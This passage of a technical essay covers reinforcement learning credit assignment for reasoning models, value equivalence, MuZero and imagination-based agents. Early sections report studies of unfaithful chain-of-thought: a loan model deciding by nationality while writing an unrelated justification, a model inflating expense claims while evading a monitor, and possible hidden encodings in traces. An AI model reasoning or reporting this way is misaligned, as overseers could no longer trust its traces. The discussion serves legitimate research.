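| The model must answer at once, with a prompt that does not ask for reasoning | 81.3% follow the rule |
| The trace stays, but the nationality in the prompt changes | About 85% of decisions stay the same |
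| As above, but the model may add to the trace | 75% stay the same |

Random guessing would follow the rule about half the time, so the model keeps roughly half to two-thirds of its improvement over chance when it has no reasoning trace. The post concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and attributes the loss of accuracy to the unfamiliar format. But when the trace and the prompt point to different decisions, the model usually follows the trace, so it evidently uses the trace even though it could often follow the rule without it.

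To reconcile these results, a commenter suggested that the model may decide based on the nationality before it writes, produce an excuse for that decision, and then read the decision back from the excuse because that is easier than finding one word in the prompt. Arditi and colleagues agreed that the trace acts as a reliable cache. In that case the trace repeats a decision the model has already made and omits the reason for it, but the model still uses the trace to retrieve the decision.

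Other commenters on the post questioned how far the result extends. One expected little vestigial reasoning under pure outcome reward with a length penalty and familiar inputs. Another pointed out that many problems, such as a twenty-line proof, are too hard to solve in one pass. The post's author replied that a model might learn to do five steps in one pass and still write out all twenty. A third commenter had trained a model to file expense claims, penalising it for openly planning to lie. The model kept inflating the amounts even after the commenter deleted its trace, but the commenter hadn't found a task where the behaviour both required planning and got past the monitor. The direct evidence therefore comes from tasks that hardly need reasoning.

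### Does reward reinforce mere correlation?

The policy gradient itself gives a reason to doubt part of the argument. Suppose that after some text s the choice of the next token has no effect on the final reward. Whatever the model writes, it can expect a reward of q. If b is the baseline that training subtracts, the average push on the weights from this position is

Σ_a π(a|s) · (q − b) · ∇ log π(a|s) = (q − b) · ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) = 0

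The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. Training raises a useless token's probability when it appears in a correct trace and lowers it when it appears in a wrong one, and on average the two effects cancel. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation do not change this, because the token does not affect the rewards.

The result holds even if the token often accompanies success. A confident phrase may tend to follow good work, but the good work is already in the text, and the gradient compares the phrase with other ways of continuing that same text. A hidden cause can't link the phrase to the answer either, because the model draws each token at random using probabilities it computes from the text. Zhang proves that when a hidden state affects both the action and the reward, a record of text, actions and rewards may not be enough to tell even whether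 an action helped or harmed. This is a much smaller problem for a model that only writes than for agents acting in an environment they can only partly see.

This suggests a different reading of another result from the loan study. Arditi and colleagues also tried rules based on other attributes, such as approving applicants whose income exceeded their expenses, or only those whose income fell short. Training tended to make the model cite an attribute more often if citing it went with correct answers before training, and less often if it went with wrong ones. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* takes this as evidence that correlation is enough to produce the change. But a model that has just written that an applicant's income exceeds their expenses is probably more likely to approve the loan, which earns reward under the first rule and loses it under the second. If so, citing income affects the reward,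 and training responds to that effect.

Training can still reinforce phrases that merely correlate with reward, because it uses a finite number of samples. In the example with four traces, a useless phrase that happens to appear in both correct traces and neither wrong one receives +1 twice. The next group may reverse this, but chance can also make the phrase so common that the model hardly ever samples an alternative, leaving later training little opportunity to undo it.

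The final reward also reaches reasoning tokens through shared weights. When training makes a useful step more likely, it changes weights that affect other text, so the wording around that step may become more common too.

GRPO also breaks the cancellation because it divides by length, so a useless sentence changes the weight of every token in the output. On average, the formula favours padding if the model's chance of success has fallen below the group's average, and brevity if it is above.

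The post's other claim, that useless reasoning tends to stay, fits the mathematics well. When the network learns to do without a step, the step's advantage falls to zero, so the reward neither reinforces nor discourages it. The penalty for drifting from the reference model then pushes the wording towards what the reference model would have written. This would explain why the loan model kept writing ordinary assessments of income and employment after its decisions came to depend on nationality.

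### What a length penalty changes

If training subtracts a small amount λ from the reward for every token, the advantage of useless text becomes negative instead of zero. With λ = 0.0001, a useless sentence of 30 tokens has an advantage of −0.003. A sentence of that length is worth keeping only if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.3 percentage points.

In GRPO, the division by the standard deviation can make even a tiny penalty powerful. If every output in a group is correct, the rewards differ only through their lengths, and λ appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

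A_i = −λ(L_i − mean length) / (λ · standard deviation of length)

So λ cancels, and the model receives a full-strength push towards shorter outputs on exactly the questions it already answers reliably.

The discount that Ayoub and colleagues used is a related way to favour short traces. It shortened responses to school mathematics problems without reducing accuracy, which suggests that some of that text was unnecessary. On the loan task, a penalty would probably remove the reasoning altogether, as a commenter on the LessWrong post predicts. The commenter adds that this would lose some information, since leftover reasoning can show what a model used to consider. The post also warns that a penalty could teach a model to pack hidden meanings into fewer words. But longer traces leave more room for hidden messages, so the net effect is uncertain.

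### Finer estimates of credit

Before GRPO, the usual way to give tokens different advantages was to train a second network to predict V(s) after every token, as in proximal policy optimization (PPO). Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether such a network could pick the best of five possible next steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems. They estimated the true value of each step by sampling 256 continuations from it. For most of training, the network's choices were close to chance. Yet it scored well on the standard quality measure for value networks, so a developer relying on that measure would have missed the problem.

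VinePPO replaces the network with sampling. At the start of each reasoning step, the program gives the model the text so far and samples nine continuations. It estimates V as the share that end in a correct answer. If three of nine succeed before a step and eight of nine after it, every token in that step gets an advantage of 5/9, or about +0.56. The program does not train directly on these continuations.

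VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO and GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems. Each training step took up to twice as long as with PPO for a model with 7 billion parameters, and up to five times as long for one with 1.1 billion. But VinePPO needed so many fewer steps that it reached PPO's best accuracy 1.51 times as fast on the larger model and 3.0 times as fast on the smaller. Both models are small by current standards, and sampling nine continuations from every reasoning step would take far more compute for a trace of 23,000 tokens.

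A method from Meta needs less sampling because it resamples from only one point. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the model predicts which step of a failed trace contains the error and generates several new continuations from there. Training then uses the rewards of those continuations. Without any outside supervision, this consistently beat both GRPO and a version that restarted from random steps. The comparison with random restarts suggests that the model's predictions were useful, so the method may help less when a model is poor at finding its mistakes.

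Zhang shows that resampling gives an unbiased estimate of a step's causal effect if the two continuations being compared start from the same state and follow the same procedure afterwards. According to the survey, however, rereading the text may not restore the model's exact internal state, which can add noise.

A process reward model instead scores each step directly. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how GRPO can use these scores. It normalises them, then gives each token the sum of the scores for its own step and all later steps. If three steps have normalised scores of +0.5, −1.2 and +0.3, the tokens in the first step get −0.4, those in the second −0.9 and those in the third +0.3. The mistake in the second step makes the first step's total negative, even though the first step was good, but does not lower the third step's total.

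The scores are also only as good as the model that produces them. Zhang classes them, along with value networks, as proxies until someone checks them against actual continuations. Of the 42 methods the survey examined in full, 32 explicitly tried to address the difficulty of verifying intermediate steps. *VeriGate* (2026), for example, uses a verifier to control step-level scores within GRPO.

Other methods need less compute because they reweight tokens using statistics that training already provides. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) lists methods that use the model's confidence, the tokens where the model is most uncertain, or Fisher's exact test for association. A token can be associated with success without contributing to it, so a method that rewards association could bring back the credit for mere correlation that the policy gradient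 cancels on average.

Zhang counts 56 credit-assignment methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 but does not rank them, because the papers' set-ups differ so much. *DTCA* (2026) still describes whole-output rewards as giving limited information about which tokens mattered.

### Rewarding a thought for what it predicts

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, avoid the long delay by giving the model a reward right after each thought. The model reads part of an ordinary document, writes a short thought c, and then predicts the next token x of the document. The reward is

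r(c) = log p(x | text so far, c) − log p̄(x | text so far)

where p̄ is the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the model that does not see the thought. If the thought raises the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is log 2.5, or about 0.92. If the thought makes the prediction worse, the reward is negative. The document supplies the correct token, so nobody has to write a checker. Within a single thought, however, all tokens still share one advantage, as in GRPO.

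On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this raised the average score across mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary pretraining on the same amount of text raised it to 30.9. After the same further training, which included reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the first version scored 42.5 and the second 39.9, so about half of the lead remained. A 12-billion-parameter model improved from 42.8 to 61.3, but its score on one mathematics competition fell from 70.6 to 57.2 before further training.

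RLP rewards a thought for improving the prediction of the next token, whether or not the thought's steps are correct. A thought that only becomes useful a page later might therefore receive no reward.

### What a planning agent has instead

An agent that plans with a learned world model can check that model every time it acts. Suppose the cart's world model predicts that a step right leads to location 3, but the cart arrives at location 2. The agent can correct the model immediately, whether or not the trip ends in a reward. A trip of eight steps gives it eight chances to correct the model.

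A language model trained with an outcome reward gets no immediate feedback when it writes an error such as "23 − 20 = 4" in its trace. It gets a single reward after the answer, which applies to the whole output. Pretraining provided an error signal at every token by comparing the model's predictions with text that people had written, but outcome-reward training has no such text to compare the trace with. RLP restores part of this signal by using the document's next token as the observation.

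The planning agent's advantage is limited to its world model. Observations can show that a prediction was wrong, but not whether the move was worth imagining or whether the agent should have imagined another before acting. The agent has to learn those decisions from their effect on later reward, so it faces the same credit-assignment problem as the language model. It also can't check its imagined steps until it carries them out, and it never carries out most of the plans it considers.

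## Why a model trained for reward need not describe the world correctly

The cart can correct its world model whenever it arrives somewhere the model didn't predict. Some of the most successful planning agents never compare predicted states with actual ones. Their world models are trained only to lead to the right rewards, values and choices of action, so a model can do well in training while being wrong about what will happen next. Similarly, a language model rewarded only for outcomes can earn that reward with incorrect reasoning.

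### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define this freedom with the Bellman operator, which looks one step ahead from a state s:

T_π[v](s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ · v(s′) ]

Here v is any function that assigns a number to each state, such as an estimate of its value. The policy π chooses the action a, which brings the reward r(s, a) and leads to the next state s′. The discount factor is γ, and E is the average over the policy's choices and the environment's random outcomes. The new estimate for s is the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. Repeating the operation makes any starting v converge to the policy's true value function v_π.

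A world model makes its own predictions of r and s′, so it has its own operator, T̃_π. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

T̃_π[v] = T_π[v] for every π in Π and every v in V

Suppose an action brings no immediate reward and leads to state A or state B with equal chance. A is worth 0 and B is worth 10, so without discounting the action is worth 5. A model might predict instead that the action always leads to C, a state worth 5. The real action never leads to C, but the model is value equivalent for this value function because it gives the right average. If A later becomes worth 10 as well, the action is worth 10, but the model still predicts C and a value of 5. An agent relying on the model would then choose a guaranteed reward of 6 over the action.

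A model can often give the right values without describing the world correctly. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that if the states form a connected space and the values and transition probabilities vary continuously, a model that always predicts a single next state can give the right expected value in a random world. The proof doesn't establish how hard that model is to learn.

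A model can even get a lower loss by predicting the fictitious state than by predicting correctly. One common loss squares the difference between the value of a next state sampled from the model and the value of the state that actually followed. The model that predicts C is always off by 5, so its loss is 25. A model that correctly predicts A or B with equal chance samples the wrong one half the time and is then off by 10, so its average loss is 50. Voelcker and colleagues show that the extra loss is the variance in the model's own predictions, and that subtracting an estimate of that variance fixes the problem for model learning.

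### How further requirements rule models out

Many models match the first value function, because any model that gives A and B equal probabilities, and C the rest, predicts a value of 5. Only the true model also matches the second function, in which A is worth 10. The two functions differ only at A, so matching both fixes the probability of A at one half. B must have the same probability as A, so C has probability zero.

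Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that adding policies or functions never enlarges the set of acceptable models, and that a model that matches every function for every policy must be the true one. A new function can rule out more models only if it isn't a combination of the old ones. For example, adding a function that doubles all the values in the first would rule out nothing more.

They also limit how much freedom remains. If the rewards are known, the set of acceptable transition models has a dimension of at most

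|S| · ( |S||A| − mk )

where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, m the number of independent policies (at most |A|) and k the number of independent functions (at most |S|). The cart has five locations and may or may not carry a load, which makes ten states, and it has two actions. A model of its transitions has 180 free numbers. Two policies and five functions leave at most 100 dimensions, and two policies and ten functions leave none. With one policy, the limit is still 100 after ten functions. If that policy always drives right, the model can predict anything at all for a step left.

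Grimm and colleagues consider this freedom useful because a small model can't represent everything and should use its capacity for what affects decisions. In their tests, which included navigating four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart, value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state. The advantage was greatest when the models were small. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also argues that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose.

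### Proper value equivalence

In practice nobody wants to match every possible function, since that would require the perfect model again. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore ask for less. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if it gives each of them its true value function:

ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π

The model now has to be right only about functions that are the value of some policy. In the example, suppose A is a dead end, B gives a reward of 10 and C gives a reward of 5, whatever the agent does. No policy can make A worth 10, so the model that predicts C doesn't have to match a function that gives A that value, and it remains acceptable.

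Unlike the original condition, this one usually allows many models even when Π contains every policy. Any policy that is optimal in one of these models is also optimal in the environment, so they are all good enough for planning. In one test, the researchers trained a model of the four rooms, where the real agent can't move diagonally. The model's trajectories contained many diagonal moves, but its errors cancelled out and it gave the right value for every policy.

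Matching all deterministic policies (those that always choose the same action in the same state) is enough to guarantee optimal planning. Leaving out even one can remove the guarantee, because it might be the only optimal policy.

### What MuZero learned

MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without knowing their rules in advance (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). It first turns the board or screen into a hidden state, a list of numbers. For each action it considers, its model computes a reward and the next hidden state. Another part of the network uses each hidden state to estimate a value and compute a policy, and a tree search uses these predictions to choose a move.

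In training, the program runs the model five steps ahead along moves the agent made. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted value with the result that followed, and the suggested policy with the outcome of the search. Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, point out that no part of this loss applies to the hidden states. The states therefore don't have to correspond to a real position, and the model isn't penalised for "C" as long as the three predictions are right.

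Grimm and colleagues classify MuZero as an instance of value equivalence. Their 2021 paper proves that, for a simplified version of MuZero and under a smoothness assumption, a low training loss guarantees a small error in proper value equivalence. But the proof covers only the policy MuZero is currently following, and optimal planning requires the model to be right about policies the agent has not tried. When Grimm and colleagues added a loss for MuZero's past policies, its Atari scores improved slightly.

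In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward each agent's learned model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total reward the real environment gave.

MuZero's predictions for its own policy were accurate only over short horizons, and the error grew with each further step. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced its training data. The errors were larger for sequences that the policy was unlikely to choose. Models from early in training also made large errors about the better policies the same agent learned later, although this was less evident in Breakout. If a model doesn't predict a higher value for a better policy, searching more deeply with that model won't help the agent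 find the policy.

He and colleagues then let the agents plan with the learned model. Normally, MuZero's policy network directs the search towards promising moves. When they removed this guidance, planning failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout, and in the pole task it did much worse than planning with the true model. With the guidance, planning improved on the policy network in the pole and landing tasks, though by much less than the true model allowed, and did not improve on it in Breakout. They conclude that the guidance keeps the search among actions whose outcomes the model predicts well.

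In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues had found that search with MuZero's learned model worked as well as search with a perfect simulator, even with ten seconds per move instead of the roughly 0.1 seconds used in training. This looks quite different from what He and colleagues found, but the Go search also had a policy network to guide it and a value network to judge positions. He and colleagues replaced the value network with simulated play to isolate the model's contribution. The Go result shows that the whole system plans well near the moves it tends to choose, but not that the model correctly predicts what would happen after a strange move.

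All of these tasks are deterministic or close to it. In *λ-models* (2023), Voelcker and colleagues report that when MuZero's loss trains the model and the value function together in a random environment, neither reaches the correct solution. They attribute this bias to randomness in the model's predictions, and in their analysis it does not occur when the model always predicts a single next state.

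### Reward-equivalent traces

A language model under outcome reward has a comparable freedom. Let x be a question, z a trace and y an answer. The average reward is

J = E_x[ Σ_y P(y | x) · R(x, y) ], where P(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

The reward R depends only on the question and the answer, so the trace affects the average reward only through P(y | x), the probability of each answer y to question x. Two models that give the same answers with the same probabilities therefore earn the same average reward, however different their reasoning is, which makes their ways of reasoning reward-equivalent. For a single question, two traces are reward-equivalent if they are equally likely to lead to a correct answer.

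Three traces for the apple problem illustrate this. The first contains the steps 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. The second adds first, with 23 + 6 = 29 and 29 − 20 = 9. The third contains 23 − 20 = 4 and 4 + 6 = 9, two errors that cancel. If the model answers 9 after each trace, all three receive the same reward, and GRPO gives them the same advantage. The trace that added manatees instead of salivary glands was an invalid trace of this kind. With small transformers, researchers can count how often such traces occur.

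A model can also change the meaning of the symbols it reasons with without affecting its reward. Suppose a model swapped the digits 3 and 4 whenever it wrote or read its reasoning traces, then swapped them back in its answers. Many sums in the traces would be false as written, but the model's accuracy would be the same.

The traces are equivalent only under the answer reward. A penalty for drifting from a reference model would favour the ordinary digits. Such pressures, along with pretraining, help determine which of these traces a model writes.

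### Where the comparison breaks down

Training evaluates both MuZero's model and a chain-of-thought trace only through their consequences, and different internal processes can have the same consequences. But after each imagined move, MuZero's model predicts a reward, a value and a policy, and training compares all three with targets. A trace trained on outcome reward has no such targets for its intermediate steps, so in this respect it is less constrained than MuZero's hidden states, and it could contain ten lines of nonsense followed by one good line.

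MuZero's hidden states begin with no meaning because the network starts from random weights, whereas a reasoning model has already learned from human text what "3" means and reads its traces accordingly. If it starts writing 4 for 3 before it has learned to read 4 as 3, it will usually get the wrong answer and lose reward. The swapped code earns full reward only once reading and writing have both changed, so training would have to pass through intermediate stages that earn less. A gradual change of meaning could avoid this loss if each stage worked as well as the last. The mathematics of equivalence doesn't establish whether training takes such a path.

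World models and reasoning traces can also be wrong in different ways. A world model is wrong if it predicts events that wouldn't happen. Many traces, such as proofs, don't predict events, and are wrong if a step doesn't follow from earlier ones. Value equivalence therefore supports an analogy with invalid traces, but its theorems don't apply to them directly.

### Would more varied tasks make reasoning more accurate?

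If the analogy holds, training on more varied tasks should leave fewer ways of reasoning that still give the right answers. In the manatee problem, the wrong step works only because the numbers of manatees and salivary glands happen to be equal. If another version has 18 manatees, the same mistake gives the wrong total. Changing the number of manatees has the same effect on this mistake as raising the value of A had on the model that predicted C.

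The strongest theoretical support comes from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. They consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to n subgoals, and whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that anyone with access to the agent's policy can work out the probability P of each transition in its environment, with an error of at most

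√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals that it can't achieve together. Because the agent is competent, its choice indicates which goal is more likely to succeed, and many such choices together give an estimate of the transition probabilities. For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent that always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1 if n = 51 and 0.05 if n = 201. But Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent optimizes only for the next step, its policy need not contain any information about the transition probabilities.

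This is consistent with proper value equivalence, where a model could be wrong about diagonal moves and still give the right value for every policy, because the four rooms had one fixed reward, while Richens and colleagues vary the goal. If the agent also had to reach the squares that the diagonal moves skip, the false model would generally give wrong values. This suggests that a few questions that require a language model to use the same facts differently may constrain its reasoning more than a thousand more questions of the same type.

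The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim. More importantly, the theorem concerns what one can extract from a policy, so a language model could have accurate knowledge in its weights and still write false steps. Varied tasks would not rule out the swapped digits either, since a consistent code works equally well on every problem.

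It is therefore a conjecture that varied training makes traces more valid. There would be evidence against it if models trained on a wider range of problems wrote invalid steps as often as equally accurate models trained on a narrower range.

### The case for true steps on hard problems

Reasoning traces with false steps can earn the same reward as true ones, but they are not necessarily easy to find. On a hard problem, true steps may be by far the easiest way to get the right answer.

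The answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Suppose a model writes a valid derivation in 5% of its attempts and always answers correctly when it does. In the other 95% it makes a mistake and gives an effectively random answer, which is right one time in a thousand. Only about 2% of its correct answers would then come from invalid derivations. If the question had a yes-or-no answer, a random answer would be right half the time, and about 90% of the correct answers would come from invalid derivations.

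Even with yes-or-no questions, training would favour valid traces on average, because they succeed every time and invalid ones only half the time. A false trace earns as much reward as a true one only if it leads to the right answer just as often. But real mistakes are not random. A model may have a shortcut that works on nearly all of its training problems, or it may work out the answer within its layers and write a largely unrelated trace. The loan model from the previous section could often follow its rule without any trace.

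Both are less likely on harder problems. A shortcut is harder to find when the solution has many steps that depend on one another. And if a problem needs more steps in sequence than the network can perform for one token, the trace has to carry intermediate results. The theorem of Richens and colleagues supports a similar conclusion for long tasks. If an agent can pursue long enough sequences of goals, it must have an accurate model of its environment even if it does only half as well as possible, although it may remain ignorant of rare transitions.

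A hard problem requires only that the trace contain the right information in a form the model can use. Ordinary true sentences are the form it learned in pretraining, so they are the most likely choice at the start of reinforcement learning. But the swapped digits would carry the same information, so the difficulty of the problem alone gives the model no reason to keep using words in their usual sense.

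## Experiments with agents that learned to use an imagined environment

In theory, an agent rewarded only for results can do well even if its world model is partly wrong. Between 2017 and 2023, researchers, many of them at DeepMind, built agents that had to learn from reward how to use a world model and how much to rely on its predictions.

### Reading imagined rollouts

Most of these experiments use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the level unsolvable. An agent that looks a few moves ahead can avoid such mistakes.

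Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a world model to predict the next screen and the reward from the current screen and a move. They then froze it and built it into an agent called I2A. Before every move, the agent goes through four steps:

1. The world model predicts the next screen for each possible move.
2. A small network that imitates the agent's own policy picks the moves that follow, and the world model predicts their results until each rollout is five steps long.
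3. An encoder turns each rollout into a list of numbers.
4. The policy network combines these lists with features of the real screen and chooses a move.

Reward from the real game trains the encoder and the policy network. Nobody specifies what the encoder should extract from a rollout, so it can learn to ignore parts of the rollout.

I2A solved 85% of levels, and over 90% with rollouts of 15 steps. A standard agent without a world model solved fewer than 60% after a billion training steps, and a larger version solved 70%. To check whether extra computation alone explained the gain, Weber and colleagues replaced the world model with one that returned the current screen unchanged. That agent did far worse than I2A, just as a row of dots could not replace reasoning steps in a language model.

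However, the standard agent was a weak baseline. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) retrained I2A in their own set-up for *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. After a billion steps, I2A solved 84% of levels, while an ordinary convolutional network with no world model solved 92%. The I2A results show that an agent can learn to benefit from imagined rollouts, but not that it needs them to play Sokoban well.

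### A faulty world model

Weber and colleagues also gave I2A a smaller world model that made worse predictions. Its errors accumulated over a five-step rollout, and objects vanished from the imagined screen or appeared twice. I2A did about as well with this model as with the accurate one. It did slightly better with the smaller model, which the researchers attributed to random differences between training runs.

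For comparison, they replaced the encoder with a fixed rule that added each rollout's predicted rewards to the estimated value of its last screen and favoured the move with the highest total. This is a simple form of Monte Carlo search. With the accurate world model, the agent with this rule did about as well as the standard agent, but with the faulty one its performance collapsed.

Weber and colleagues conclude that I2A can learn to use the early steps of a rollout and ignore the later ones, where errors have built up. They did not measure which steps the agent used. Ignoring the later steps is probably not the whole explanation, because the Monte Carlo agent failed even with the best rollout length between one and five steps. I2A could also extract information other than the total reward and fall back on the real screen. The Monte Carlo results come from single training runs, so the exact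 size of the difference is uncertain.

### Paying for each imagined step

I2A imagines the same amount before every move. Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, trained an agent to decide how long to continue. It has to fire a spaceship's thrusters once so that the ship reaches its mothership 11 time steps later, despite the gravity of up to five planets. One network, the controller, proposes a thrust. Another, the manager, either carries it out or sends it to a world model, which predicts where the ship would go. The controller then uses the prediction to propose a better thrust. The manager can request up to ten predictions and learns to minimise

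total loss = task loss + τ × number of predictions

where the task loss measures how far the ship ends up from its target and τ is the price of a prediction. If another prediction would reduce the task loss by 0.05, it is worth requesting at a price of 0.035 but not at 0.09. A length penalty on reasoning tokens sets up the same trade-off.

The manager used more predictions in difficult scenes and fewer when the penalty for each prediction rose. Its total loss was typically 11% lower than that of the best agent with a fixed number of predictions when it used a learned world model, and 15% lower when it used a perfect simulation.

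With five planets, even a crude world model cut the average task loss from 0.583 without imagination to 0.375, and a better model cut it to 0.117. When the manager could choose between these two models, it mostly used the better one unless that one carried a much larger penalty, so it had learned which was more reliable. But only 9% of the versions with two models beat the best agent with a fixed number of predictions. Hamrick and colleagues partly attribute this to a training term that encouraged the manager to vary its choices.

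*Learning model-based planning from scratch* (Pascanu, Li and colleagues, 2017) extended this design to tasks with several actions in a row. Its Imagination-Based Planner also chooses whether to imagine an action from the real situation or from a situation it has already imagined. On a spaceship task, an agent that could do both beat agents that could do only one. In a preliminary maze experiment with a perfect world model, its average reward was about 25% closer to the best possible. When the penalty for imagining increased, the spaceship agent imagined less and eventually not at all, and it flew worse.

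In the Imagination-Based Planner, the penalty for imagining affects only the manager, while the controller learns from the task loss alone. In a language model, the same policy writes the reasoning and decides when to stop, so a length penalty can change how the model reasons as well as how long it reasons.

### How Thinker works

*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) made imagination part of the decision process, so that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can learn to plan. In each stage of K = 20 steps, the agent takes its first 19 actions in a learned world model and the last one in the real game.

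In each imaginary step, the agent chooses a move and the world model predicts the result. The agent also decides whether to reset, which starts the next rollout from the real position. After five moves the program forces a reset, because predictions further ahead may be inaccurate.

The agent does not have to compare 19 imagined screens by itself. The program keeps a tree of the imagined positions and calculates a return for each rollout:

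g = r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ + γⁿv̂ₙ

Here r̂₁ to r̂ₙ are the predicted rewards, and v̂ₙ is the predicted value of the position after n moves. Suppose γ = 0.97, and a two-move rollout earns a reward of 1 on the second move and reaches a position worth 8. Its return is 0.97 + 7.53 = 8.50. If another two-move rollout earns no reward and leaves a box stuck, and the resulting position is worth 2, its return is 1.88.

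For each possible move, the agent receives the average and highest returns found so far and the number of visits. It also receives the predicted reward and value, and the suggestions of a base policy, a network that learns to imitate the agent's real moves without planning. In Sokoban, this summary of the tree contains 79 numbers. The agent can also access the world model's hidden state.

Imaginary steps earn no game reward. Each step is discounted by γ^(1/K), here about 0.9985, so a stage of 20 steps is discounted as much as one ordinary move. Hanna and Corrado suggested the same adjustment for thoughts that take less time than actions.

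The main experiments made a small exception to the rule that the agent earns no reward for imagining. Chung and colleagues gave the agent a planning reward when it found a rollout with a higher return than the previous best in the stage, and reduced this reward to zero over training. Leaving it out made little difference. They applied it only to imaginary steps, because an agent could otherwise collect it by repeatedly imagining a good plan while doing nothing in the game. A process reward for promising reasoning could create a similar problem if the model could earn it without finishing the task.

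### What Thinker learned to imagine

After 50 million frames of real play, Thinker solved 94.5% of Sokoban levels, while the same learning algorithm without the world model solved 56.7%. Both agents had the same amount of real experience, but Thinker used more computation. Training took about seven days with Thinker and one day without it.

Thinker had also learned which moves were worth imagining. When Chung and colleagues replaced its imaginary actions with random ones, its performance fell sharply. A standard tree search using Thinker's trained world model needed 1,280 simulations to match the agent's performance with a 20-step stage.

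In one Sokoban position, the agent imagined four rollouts in which it pushed different boxes, then followed the third, which had a high predicted return, for its next five moves. It tended to reset when a rollout was going badly, for instance after an imagined push left a box stuck. Tree search, by contrast, resets whenever it reaches a new position, however good that position is.

The agent failed to learn without the base policy and its value estimates. It also failed when it had neither the summary of returns nor a memory of earlier steps, although either one was enough. In the thought MDP, a thought is useful only if the agent already has a behaviour for it to trigger. Thinker also needs a way to judge what it has imagined, because few five-move rollouts reach the end of a level.

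### Imagined screens that people can check

Thinker's world model has two parts. One predicts screens and rewards, and the other uses those screens to predict values and a policy. Training compares the predictions of both parts with what happened in the real game. Errors in the value predictions cannot change the part that predicts screens, so training can't make the value estimates more accurate by distorting the imagined screens. People can watch the rollouts as a video and compare them with what happens when the agent makes those moves.

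This design also improved performance in Sokoban. Chung and colleagues tested a single network that, like MuZero, predicted rewards, values and policies but not screens. It did much worse with the same number of frames.

A clear picture can still leave out what matters most. When training compared predicted and real screens pixel by pixel, the imagined screens of the Atari game Breakout looked sharp but had no ball, because the ball covers so few pixels that omitting it barely increased the error. The final version instead compares the features that the value network extracts from each screen, and it learned to predict the ball early in training. In the terms Emmons and colleagues use for reasoning traces, the screens without a ball were legible but lacked coverage.

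The screens show what the agent considered but do not explain its choice, because its policy is a neural network that combines them with the summary and the hidden state.

### Plans in a network without a world model

Thinker's closest competitor in Sokoban had no separate world model. Guez and colleagues built it from recurrent layers, whose memory carries over from one step to the next and has the same grid layout as the board. In the best version, DRC(3,3), three layers run three times before each move. The network is trained only on the game's reward, and no part of it has to predict the next screen. DRC(3,3) solved 99% of test levels after a billion steps. Chung and colleagues report that it had solved 93% at 50 million frames, so Thinker's advantage over it was small.

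Guez and colleagues judge planning by behaviour, expecting a planning agent to cope with new levels, learn from little data and benefit from extra time to think. Their agent solved considerably more levels when given extra computation before its first move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) measured this benefit over the course of training by giving the network eight extra thinking steps. The benefit emerged within 70 million training steps, then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones. The decline on medium levels resembles Hanna and Corrado's corridor experiment, where the agent stopped thinking first at locations close to the goal.

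An agent might show such behaviour without forming a plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked inside a DRC network for plans, signs that the network evaluates them by their consequences, and evidence that the plans affect its moves.

They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict two things about each square of the board from the network's memory. One was the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the other was the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, so it was unlikely to work out the plan for itself. The probes did far better than similar ones given the board instead of the network's memory.

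The predicted directions, when drawn on the board, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, although some routes had gaps. In one level, the network began with an obvious route, detected that it was blocked and formed a longer one. The network extended routes forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time. Bush and colleagues could steer the agent by changing these plans inside the network, which is good evidence that the plans influenced its moves. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines the same kind of network in more detail and describes how channels of its hidden state represent a plan.

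### How far an agent should trust its thoughts

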